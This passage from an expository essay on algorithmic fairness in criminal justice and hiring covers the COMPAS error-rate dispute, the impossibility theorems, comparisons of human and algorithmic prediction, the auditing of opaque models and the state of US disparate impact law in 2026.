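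American law is a further obstacle to correcting predictions. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, when a government body classifies people by race, and Mayson writes that almost everyone accepts that risk tools should exclude race. Banks and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court is making even indirect corrections risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored black ones. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it narrowed the use of race to remedy unequal effects in voting districts. In a June 2026 opinion that does not bind the courts, Justice Department lawyers concluded that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment was unconstitutional because it pushed employers into decisions based on race.

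None of these decisions concerned algorithms, and legal scholars disagree about how far the rulings apply to them. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang think courts are likely to treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Pauline Kim argues that using racial data to remove bias from a model does not classify anyone by race. *Ricci* may also be narrower than it looks, since the firefighters had already spent months preparing for the exam when the city threw out the results. When an employer tests a model before using it, applicants have not yet relied on it.

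On the stricter reading, an employer who found that a hiring model favoured white applicants could break the law by retraining it to narrow the gap. If the employer never checked, the model could use shopping habits and addresses as proxies for race without anyone considering race. Disparate impact law is the main legal tool against this unintentional use of proxies.

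## COMPAS and the dispute over unequal error rates

COMPAS does not use race, but it became the best-known example of an algorithm accused of racism after ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias* in May 2016. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) began with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after the pair. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had stolen $86.35 worth of tools from a shop and had already spent five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse burglary.

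Any tool with moderate accuracy will produce pairs like this, so the case against COMPAS depends on the statistics. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, apart from traffic tickets, some minor ordinance violations and arrests for missing court.

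COMPAS classifies scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters combined medium and high into one "higher risk" label. They had two years of follow-up data on 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
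| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders labelled low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk label. Raising the cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, widened the first gap. When the reporters counted only high scores, black defendants who were not arrested again were three times as likely as their white counterparts to have the label.

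*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly required two years of follow-up only for people without a new arrest. A man assessed 18 months before the records ended stayed in the data if he had a new arrest and dropped out if he did not. This inflates the base rates and the share of high-risk labels that proved right. It does not affect the false positive rates, which count only people without a new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

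### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, replied by citing the last row of the table. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarises its argument that a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both races, a property called predictive parity. Three other researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, reported that COMPAS was also calibrated by race. If anything, the labels slightly understated the recorded risk of black defendants, since 35% of black defendants labelled low risk had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants given the same label.

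The two sides measured different things. A judge deciding how much to trust a higher-risk label needs to know how often such labels are right, and that rate was about the same whatever the defendant's race. But among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway differed greatly by race.

Chouldechova showed that a tool usually cannot satisfy both of them. Her result follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of high-risk labels that prove right (the "positive predictive value"), FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N people:

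- pN people reoffend, and the tool labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk;
- for every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV;
- (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and dividing the wrong labels by this number gives the false positive rate.

The N cancels out, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool labels 325 of them high risk, along with about 217 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 217 out of 500, or 43%. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool labels 260 of them high risk, along with about 173 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 173 out of 600, or 29%. The false positive rates differ because the groups have different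 base rates.

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates and equally reliable labels, COMPAS's false positive rates, false negative rates or both had to differ between the two groups.

A designer can choose which inequality to accept. One option is to keep the labels equally reliable and equalise the false positive rates. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then have to label about 70% of black reoffenders low-risk, compared with 48% of white ones. Another option is to equalise both error rates, for example with a different cut-off for each race, and accept that the labels will be less reliable for one group. If both groups in the example had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35%, a high-risk label would be right 68% of the time in the first group and 59% in the second. Chouldechova thinks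 the second option may be better in some cases. But a judge who knew about the difference in reliability would have a reason to treat two people with the same label differently because of their race.

Unequal false positive rates matter most when the label leads to punishment. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. With the error rates in the ProPublica data, among defendants who were never going to reoffend, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. Longer criminal records explain only part of the difference. Among people without a new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

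#### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's formula concerns yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set out three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score;
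- balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

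p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

If the balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. When x is less than 1, the equation requires y/(1 − x) to equal p/(1 − p) in both groups, which is impossible because p differs between them. So x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means that everyone who reoffends has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0.

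Suppose, for example, that two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and that reoffenders in both groups have an average risk score of 60%. Calibration then requires people who do not reoffend to have an average score of 40% in the first group and 27% in the second. The researchers also proved that the conditions can be met approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

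### People face the same arithmetic

Both results apply however the predictions are made. A bail judge who jails some defendants and releases others is also applying a yes-or-no label, so the formula holds for her decisions. If she is right equally often about the black and white defendants she considers dangerous, and the two groups' base rates differ, her error rates for the groups must differ too. Picard and colleagues found that in New York in 2015, among defendants who had no new arrest, judges jailed a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants.

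ProPublica's figures therefore cannot show whether COMPAS discriminates more than judges do, because the study did not measure the judges' own error rates for the same people. The formula also does not guarantee that judges and tools have equally large gaps in error rates between groups. Someone who labelled 40% of each group high risk by drawing lots would have a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 60% in both groups, even though the labels would be useless for predicting reoffending.

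Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people on the same Broward cases. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants that listed sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. After each prediction, the participant learned whether it was right. Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A second group saw the same descriptions with the defendant's race added. The table gives the error rates when the participants' majority vote was used as the prediction for each case.

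| Who predicts | False positives, black | False positives, white | False negatives, black | False negatives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who did not know the defendant's race | 37% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| People who knew it | 40% | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| COMPAS | 40% | 25% | 31% | 48% |

People who did not know a defendant's race still had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white defendants. They used age and criminal record, which differ by race in these data, to predict an outcome that also differs by race. The gap was 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for people who knew the defendant's race and 15 for COMPAS. On this evidence, most of the inequality that ProPublica found would remain if people made the predictions from the same facts.

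The participants weren't judges, though, and had an unusually easy task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people across four sets of cases. Only some participants learned the outcome after each case. For two sets of cases from other states, some participants also saw ten extra facts on subjects such as work, education and drug use.

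The earlier result held for the original cases. People were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The gap was wider when participants had to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime, as only 11% of the defendants were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback, counting only their last ten predictions, and 60% without it.

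Feedback mattered because people are bad at using base rates that they only read about. The researchers repeatedly told participants how rare violence was, but those without feedback still predicted it far too often. Their accuracy was 60%, so they were wrong in 40 of every 100 cases. At most 11 of those errors can have been missed offenders, so at least 29 must have been false predictions of violence. Participants who saw the outcomes learned from experience how rare violence was and adjusted their predictions. In the original experiment, 48% of defendants had a new arrest, so overestimating risk led to fewer errors.

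Predicting that no defendant would commit violence would score about as well as COMPAS's 89%, so the comparison of rankings is more informative. In one of the other sets of cases, Lin and colleagues gave participants the longer descriptions and no feedback. The half of defendants whom participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected from a random ranking. The half whom an existing risk assessment tool ranked riskiest included 74%. The extra facts improved the researchers' own statistical model but helped people little or not at all.

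Courtrooms resemble the harder experimental conditions. A judge hears far more than five facts, many of them irrelevant, and seldom learns what happened to the people she released. But she also has training and information that the participants lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat such experiments as fair comparisons of humans and tools on a simplified task. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy but not racial gaps, so their study supports the claim that tools predict better but does not show whether they discriminate less.

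### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

No method can equalise everything, so it matters which inequalities are unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that unequal error rates need not be unfair. He imagines people in two rooms, each person holding a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the marking and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

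Suppose there are 100 people in each room and only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Room A has 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Room B has 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. On average:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 56 | 32 |
| Predictions of heads | 60 | 20 |
| Share of those predictions that prove right | 80% | 80% |
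| False positive rate | 12 of 44 (27%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 56 (14%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The false positive rate is more than four times as high in Room A. But the algorithm uses all the information anyone could have about each coin and makes the same prediction for identical coins, whichever room they are in. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair to everyone, so fairness cannot require equal error rates. Of the statistical criteria he considers, the example rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements of fairness. He allows that a fair prediction may still be part of an unjust policy or reflect an unjust history.

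His argument refutes the claim that unequal error rates prove unfairness. It is less helpful for judging a real tool, because COMPAS scores are based on a few recorded facts, not a person's true chance of reoffending, and the arrests used to check its predictions may suffer from label bias. A calibrated tool can also be obviously unjust. Suppose a tool ignored the records of everyone in one group and gave them all the group's average risk of 30%. The scores would be calibrated, since 30% of the group would reoffend. But if a court jailed everyone with a score above 25%, it would jail the whole group, including all the people who would not reoffend. The group's false positive rate of 100% would make the problem clear.

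In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. She distinguishes what decision-makers should believe from what they should do. Predictive parity concerns belief, because it measures whether the same label is equally good evidence about people of different races. Hellman thinks fairness is mainly about how people are treated, and the balance between false positives and false negatives bears more directly on that. A court that wrongly jails many people to avoid releasing a few offenders has decided that releasing an offender is much worse than jailing someone wrongly. If it strikes that balance differently for different races, it may be giving less weight to the interests of one of them.

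In the Broward data, COMPAS wrongly labelled 151 black defendants higher risk for every 100 black reoffenders it wrongly labelled lower risk. For white defendants, the figure was 76. Hellman argues that this difference suggests unfairness but does not prove it.

In the coin example, the balance of errors differs between the rooms even though the algorithm applies the same cut-off to everyone. It makes 12 false positive and 8 false negative errors in Room A, and 4 and 16 in Room B. An unequal balance of errors is therefore a reason to investigate whether the tool uses weaker information about one group, whether the recorded outcome is distorted, and whether better inputs would reduce the errors. A comparison with judges requires investigating their decisions in the same way.

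### The claim that models make the bias worse

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) go further than ProPublica did. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, they argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores, that statistical models amplify this bias, and that correcting it need not make predictions meaningfully worse.

For the first claim, they compared black people with otherwise similar people of other races in 60,789 COMPAS score records, using three methods. The first gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their racial group. The second pairs similar people and discards the rest. The third, a "causal forest", uses many decision trees to sort people into similar groups. They estimated that black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher.

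All three methods assume that the data include every important difference between the people compared. According to the article, criminal history was among the things held equal, but its list of variables includes no prior arrests, prior convictions or current charge. The list does include sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and legal status. A black man with four convictions could therefore count as similar to a white man with none. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which is probably based on the risk score. Holding a consequence of the score equal can hide part of a real difference.

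The estimates could still describe the total effect of being black, including the effect of heavier policing on a person's record, but these data cannot separate heavier policing from more offending as causes of longer records. The estimates also don't show that COMPAS would score two people with the same record differently because of race. ProPublica and Chouldechova provide better evidence of an unexplained difference because both adjusted for the number of prior offences, although neither could adjust for everything in the COMPAS questionnaire.

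The second claim rests on a logistic regression that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained on the same data. COMPAS labelled black people high risk 2.07 times as often as others, and the new model did so 2.66 times as often. But they trained the new model to predict COMPAS's labels, not arrests, so its results cannot show that COMPAS amplifies the bias in arrest data.

The imitation does show how yes-or-no labels can widen a gap between groups. Suppose COMPAS labels 60% of people in jail and 30% of people on probation high risk, and a model predicts those labels knowing only whether each person is in jail or on probation. The model makes the fewest mistakes by labelling everyone in jail high risk and nobody on probation. If 60% of black people and 40% of white people are in jail and the rest are on probation, COMPAS labels 48% of black people and 42% of white people high risk, but the model labels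 60% and 40%. If the model instead gave the probability that COMPAS would label each person high risk, its averages would be 48% and 42%, the same as COMPAS's rates.

In ProPublica's figures, COMPAS's labels also amplify the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants. Black defendants were about 1.3 times as likely as white defendants to have a new arrest but 1.7 times as likely to have a higher-risk label. The coin-reading algorithm does this too, since it predicts heads three times as often in Room A although heads come up less than twice as often there. This amplification comes from applying a cut-off to a score, and a judge can also produce it when she turns her impressions of risk into a decision to jail or release.

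#### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The third claim is partly right. Where arrests suffer from label bias, a tool that predicts them less accurately may predict crime just as well or better. Forcing a model to label equal shares of two groups high risk removes an error if label bias explains the whole gap in arrests between them, but adds one if the groups' real offending differs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They find no good evidence that black Americans commit more crime, though researchers disagree about this for serious violence.

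Their own test gives this argument little support. They checked their models against the records of 1,244 people, which show that 441 reoffended. The ordinary model labelled 210 of those 441 high risk, while the model that had to treat equal shares of each group as low risk labelled only 20 high risk. It met the constraint by calling about 98% of black people and about 99% of everyone else low risk. Biased policing of black people would not make this harmless, because the model also missed 171 of the 179 reoffenders who were not black.

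A second constraint, which aims at equal error rates, had better results.

| | Ordinary model | Model with the error-rate constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 77% | 76% |
| Black people wrongly labelled high risk | 96 of 359 | 27 of 359 |
| Others wrongly labelled high risk | 45 of 444 | 12 of 444 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 290 of 441 | 180 of 441 |

Wrong high-risk labels fell by almost three-quarters, while the share of correct predictions hardly changed. That is a gain for people who would not have reoffended, but the constrained model also missed 110 more people who did reoffend. Black people who did not reoffend were still almost three times as likely as others to be labelled high risk. Most of the change came from labelling half as many people high risk, which a court could also achieve by raising the cut-off for everyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not compare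 the constrained model with an ordinary one that labels equally few people high risk. They also do not test any of their models against violent crime, the outcome they argue courts should care about.

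## Whether opaque models hide discrimination or expose it

ProPublica's reporters could count COMPAS's errors, but they could not check how it calculated a score, because its vendor keeps the formula secret. A published model can be opaque too. Even if the economists who studied New York had printed all their boosted trees, nobody could have worked out the next defendant's score by reading them. And a formula short enough to memorise may come with no record of why its developers chose to predict one outcome rather than another, or which cases they left out.

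| Source of opacity | What it can conceal | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret formula | A direct penalty for a protected trait, or wrong arithmetic | The formula, or permission to run it |
| Complexity | A combination of inputs that stands in for race | Permission to run the model on many cases |
| Missing records | A biased choice of outcome, inputs or training cases | The training data and a record of the choices |

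An employer who wants to discriminate could do so through the choice of training data or the choice of outcome to predict. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst called this "masking" in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that hires only the least productive minority applicants for a while, then trains a model on how its workers performed. If the model's inputs include race or a proxy for it, the model will give later minority applicants lower scores, and it will look accurate on the firm's own data. A firm could also choose to predict hours at the desk instead of work completed, knowing that women with children would score worse.

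### A secret formula in court

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge may use a risk score at sentencing when nobody in the courtroom can see the formula. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited that rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

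Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score without knowing how COMPAS weighed each fact. His expert witness testified that the court did not know which population the tool had compared him with. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the score, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other facts made the score wrong. It also noted that the trial judge had seen no more of the formula than he had.

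The ruling lets Wisconsin judges consider COMPAS as long as the score does not decide the sentence. The report to the judge must also include warnings that the vendor keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

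The warning about minority offenders is of little practical use. A judge who reads that black defendants' scores may be too high does not learn by how much, so she cannot correct for it. The court's point about equal access is also weak, since neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the model calculated the score.

A parole case suggests that checking the answers used to calculate a score is not enough. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) describe how Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a COMPAS score based on a wrong answer. He found the mistake only afterwards. He could prove that the answer was wrong but not that it had changed his score, so the decision stood.

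### Rebuilding COMPAS from outside

Rudin and colleagues also tried to work out the formula from the Broward County data. The vendor's documentation describes a weighted sum in which a higher age and a later first arrest lower the score and everything else raises it. Someone who is being arrested for the first time and has no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the documentation is right, a plot of everyone's raw score against age should have a straight lower edge.

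The edge is curved, with each extra year lowering the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after that. This matters for the argument about race because black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's adjustment for age did not account for this curve, and so may have attributed to race a difference that was due to age.

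They then subtracted the part of the score due to age and tried to predict the rest, with and without race. In their best model, adding race cut the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 points. They conclude that, after allowing for age and criminal record, COMPAS depends only weakly on race, if at all.

The small improvement in prediction that Rudin and colleagues found from adding race to the model doesn't rule out a racial gap large enough to matter. Suppose black and white defendants are equally numerous, and black defendants score 0.24 points higher than otherwise similar white defendants. Adding race would then improve the model by about as much as they found. For a defendant under 33, a four-year difference in age would also change the score by 0.24 points.

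The researchers had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, so they could not say what accounted for the rest of the score. They also found people with long records and very low scores. One man had the lowest possible score, a 1, despite a history that included cocaine trafficking and the battery of a pregnant woman. His score should have been higher according to the published description of COMPAS, so they suspect that someone entered his record wrongly, but only the vendor could confirm it. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items, so if clerks got 1% of them wrong, about three-quarters of forms would contain at least one mistake.

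Publishing a formula does not prevent data-entry mistakes. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's record into a tool much simpler than COMPAS, and the man killed a bystander after his release. But when the formula is published, either side can correct the entry and recalculate the score in minutes. COMPAS's formula is unpublished, and two teams that studied it using largely the same public data reached opposite conclusions about race. Neither could settle the matter.

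### The comparison with human secrecy

Kleinberg and colleagues reply that human decisions are even harder to examine. People lie about their motives and often do not know them. In a series of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. Participants kept denying that the others had influenced them, even though the psychologists asked in every way they could think of. A manager who says he picked the applicants who seemed like good workers may also be sincerely mistaken about his reasons.

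Researchers can test employers for discrimination by sending them invented applications. When Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical résumés with black-sounding names. This is strong evidence of discrimination among those employers as a whole, but it cannot show that one of them rejected a particular applicant because of her race, since nobody can repeat that decision with only her race changed. With a model, an investigator can resubmit the same application with one fact changed and see whether the result changes.

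Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code. They argue that investigators can run the model to find out, but should mostly examine the choices people made in building it. They distinguish the screener, which takes the facts about one person and returns a score, from the trainer, which builds the screener out of past cases. People tend to call both programs by one name. Once people have chosen the outcome, the inputs and the training cases, the trainer produces the screener mechanically, so any bias in the screener must come from those choices, unless someone has tampered with it.

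#### Dividing up a gap

This makes it possible, in principle, to divide a gap in scores among its causes. Let D stand for the average difference between two groups. Let f be the true outcome, g the recorded outcome that the developers chose, h the best possible prediction of g from the inputs, and t the score that the screener actually gives. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

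The first term is the real difference between the groups. The bracketed terms are the amounts that the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training each add to that difference.

In the earlier example, two groups offend equally often but have recorded rearrest rates of 6% and 9%, and the model's only input is whether someone lives in the north or the south of the city. Suppose poor training data also make the model overestimate the rearrest rate in the north by half a percentage point.

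| Measure | Gap between the groups | What added to it or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| True offending, f | 0 | |
| Recorded arrests, g | 3.0 points | Outcome: +3.0 |
| Best prediction from the address, h | 1.1 points | Inputs: −1.9 |
| Actual scores, t | 1.4 points | Training: +0.3 |

The crude input offsets most of the damage from the developers' poor choice of outcome, so someone who saw only the final gap of 1.4 points would miss how poor that choice was.

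The equation is always true because everything except D(t) cancels out, but its terms are hard to measure. An auditor with the training data can calculate the gaps in g and t and estimate h well. Calculating the gap in f requires knowing who really offended, which courts cannot observe, so splitting up a gap works best where the real outcome eventually becomes known, as with sales or unpaid loans.

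#### The records an investigator needs

Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep the training data, the choice of outcome, the list of available inputs, the training procedure and the finished screening model. An investigator could then retrain the model from these records. If the new model is much more accurate than the firm's, the firm did poor work or tampered with the result. The investigator could also run the training procedure on invented data in which black applicants are more productive, and check whether the resulting model still ranks white applicants higher. Comparing the training cases with everyone who applied would expose a firm that had hired only the weakest minority applicants.

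A firm's choice of which outcome to predict is harder to police, because records show what it chose but not why. Still, a firm that claims to value attendance most will have trouble defending that claim if its bonuses have always depended on sales.

Storage could be expensive for services such as web search that constantly retrain their models. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, after the 2008 financial crisis, American law made firms keep records of every trade in the $400 trillion swaps market.

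### Who has had access

Their case depends on access to the algorithm, which outsiders have seldom had. Neither Loomis nor Rudin and colleagues had it. The team that found the fault in the hospital algorithm had its inputs and scores. The economists who studied New York could examine their algorithms fully because they had built them, but no court uses those algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues are describing what the law could require, and they acknowledge that public agencies often buy tools from companies that guard the workings as intellectual property. Courts that use the PSA avoid this secrecy because its points table is public.

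Even with full access to a model, an investigator can't always detect bias by changing one fact at a time. In the example with two districts, changing a defendant's group from A to B doesn't change his score, because the model was never given the group. The model could still be biased. Changing his address from north to south lowers the score, but this doesn't show whether the address matters because of crime or because of policing.

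It is also unclear what it means to change only a person's race. A black man's race may have affected where he lives and how often the police have stopped him. If we hold those facts fixed, we compare him with a white man whose neighborhood and history of police stops are unusual for white men.

Rerunning a single case with the person's race changed is a good test for the direct use of race, but most risk assessment tools already exclude race as an input. To find proxies for race, an investigator has to score whole groups and compare the scores of people of different races who go on to behave in the same way, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. This requires data on outcomes as well as the model.

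### Whether simple models are the answer

Rudin and colleagues would rather replace secret models than audit them. They cite several studies, some on the Broward data, in which models based on age and counts of past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones. Some of these models are short enough for a judge to memorise. Simple models can still have unequal error rates. One that used only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, but everyone can see what it does and argue about whether using age is acceptable.

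*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) models a college that ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Disadvantaged applicants are less often highly qualified, but two applicants with the same full record are equally good whatever their group. A simple ranking ignores some of the record and gives all applicants who match on the rest the same score, which is their average quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any such ranking, there is a more complex one that is at least as good at every admission rate, and sometimes better, on both the average quality of those admitted and the share from the disadvantaged group.

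Suppose 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants all have the same grades, and the college has 90 places. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a quality of 10, and the others have a quality of 6.

| How the college ranks applicants | Average quality of those admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
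|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 7.8 | 50% |
| Ignores essays but considers group | 8.4 | 0% |
| Puts disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then draws lots | 8.3 | 61% |
| Reads everyone's essays | 10 | 33% |

The third row is better than the first on both counts, as the theorem implies. The second row illustrates another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results. Once the college stops reading essays, an applicant's group carries information about the unread essay, so a college that cares only about quality has a new reason to discriminate. They see the same mechanism in "ban the box" laws and in human stereotypes, which also treat different people as if they were alike.

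The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and it does not show that the most accurate model is the fairest. In the last row, reading every essay raises quality but cuts the disadvantaged share from 50% to 33%. The ranking that improves both quality and that share depends on reading essays selectively by group, which the law may forbid. In New York, the complex boosted trees had a larger unwarranted disparity than the simple regression. The theorem also relies on one definition of simplicity, which covers short decision trees and models that ignore some inputs, but not every model a person can understand.

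A complex model may gain little accuracy when a court record contains only a few useful facts, and a formula that a defendant can check seems more valuable in that case. A college or an employer with richer information loses more accuracy by ignoring it.

### What a claimant has to prove

American constitutional law makes human discrimination difficult to prove with statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented evidence that death sentences were more common when the offender was black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his claim. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the Court required proof of discrimination in his particular case, which is very hard to find because human judgement is opaque.

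If a model used race, an investigator could get that proof by rerunning the defendant's case with a different race. But a tool that excludes race would pass this test, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not cover disparate impact. A defendant who objects to a proxy for race in a bail tool therefore has much the same problem as McCleskey.

Claimants are better placed in employment and housing, where statutes cover disparate impact. Courts generally follow three steps, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out:

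1. The claimant shows that a neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The claimant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal without undue hardship.

Algorithms could make the last step much easier. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Suppose two hiring models each correctly assess 160 of 200 past applicants. One recommends 60 white and 30 black applicants, and the other recommends 50 white and 40 black applicants. On these figures, the firm would lose no accuracy by using the second. It should test that model on new applicants, because a developer who tries thousands of models will find some that look fairer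 by chance.

A claimant usually cannot search for a less discriminatory model the way the firm can. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, the straightforward ways of finding one require the trained model or a large part of its training data. Courts also reject hypothetical alternatives, so unless a court orders the firm to hand over the model or data, the claimant has to produce a better model without them.

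Courts also disagree about how good the alternative must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some require it to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested "comparably effective". Kleinberg and colleagues imagine two models, one of which selects workers who are 1% more productive but hires 10% fewer minority workers. Nobody could have put numbers on that tradeoff with human recruiters. The model that hires more minority workers would fail the "equally effective" standard but might meet the "comparably effective" one.

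### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies are abandoning the disparate impact standard just as these methods are becoming available. An April 2025 executive order directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Education Department has dropped the standard and that the Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission has also said it will not bring disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

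A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule removed disparate impact from the main federal regulation on credit discrimination on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The standard had been there since 1977. The bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never permitted disparate impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* quotes a former bureau official who thinks courts may well reject the rule. For now, the rule mainly affects products such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers most home mortgages, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

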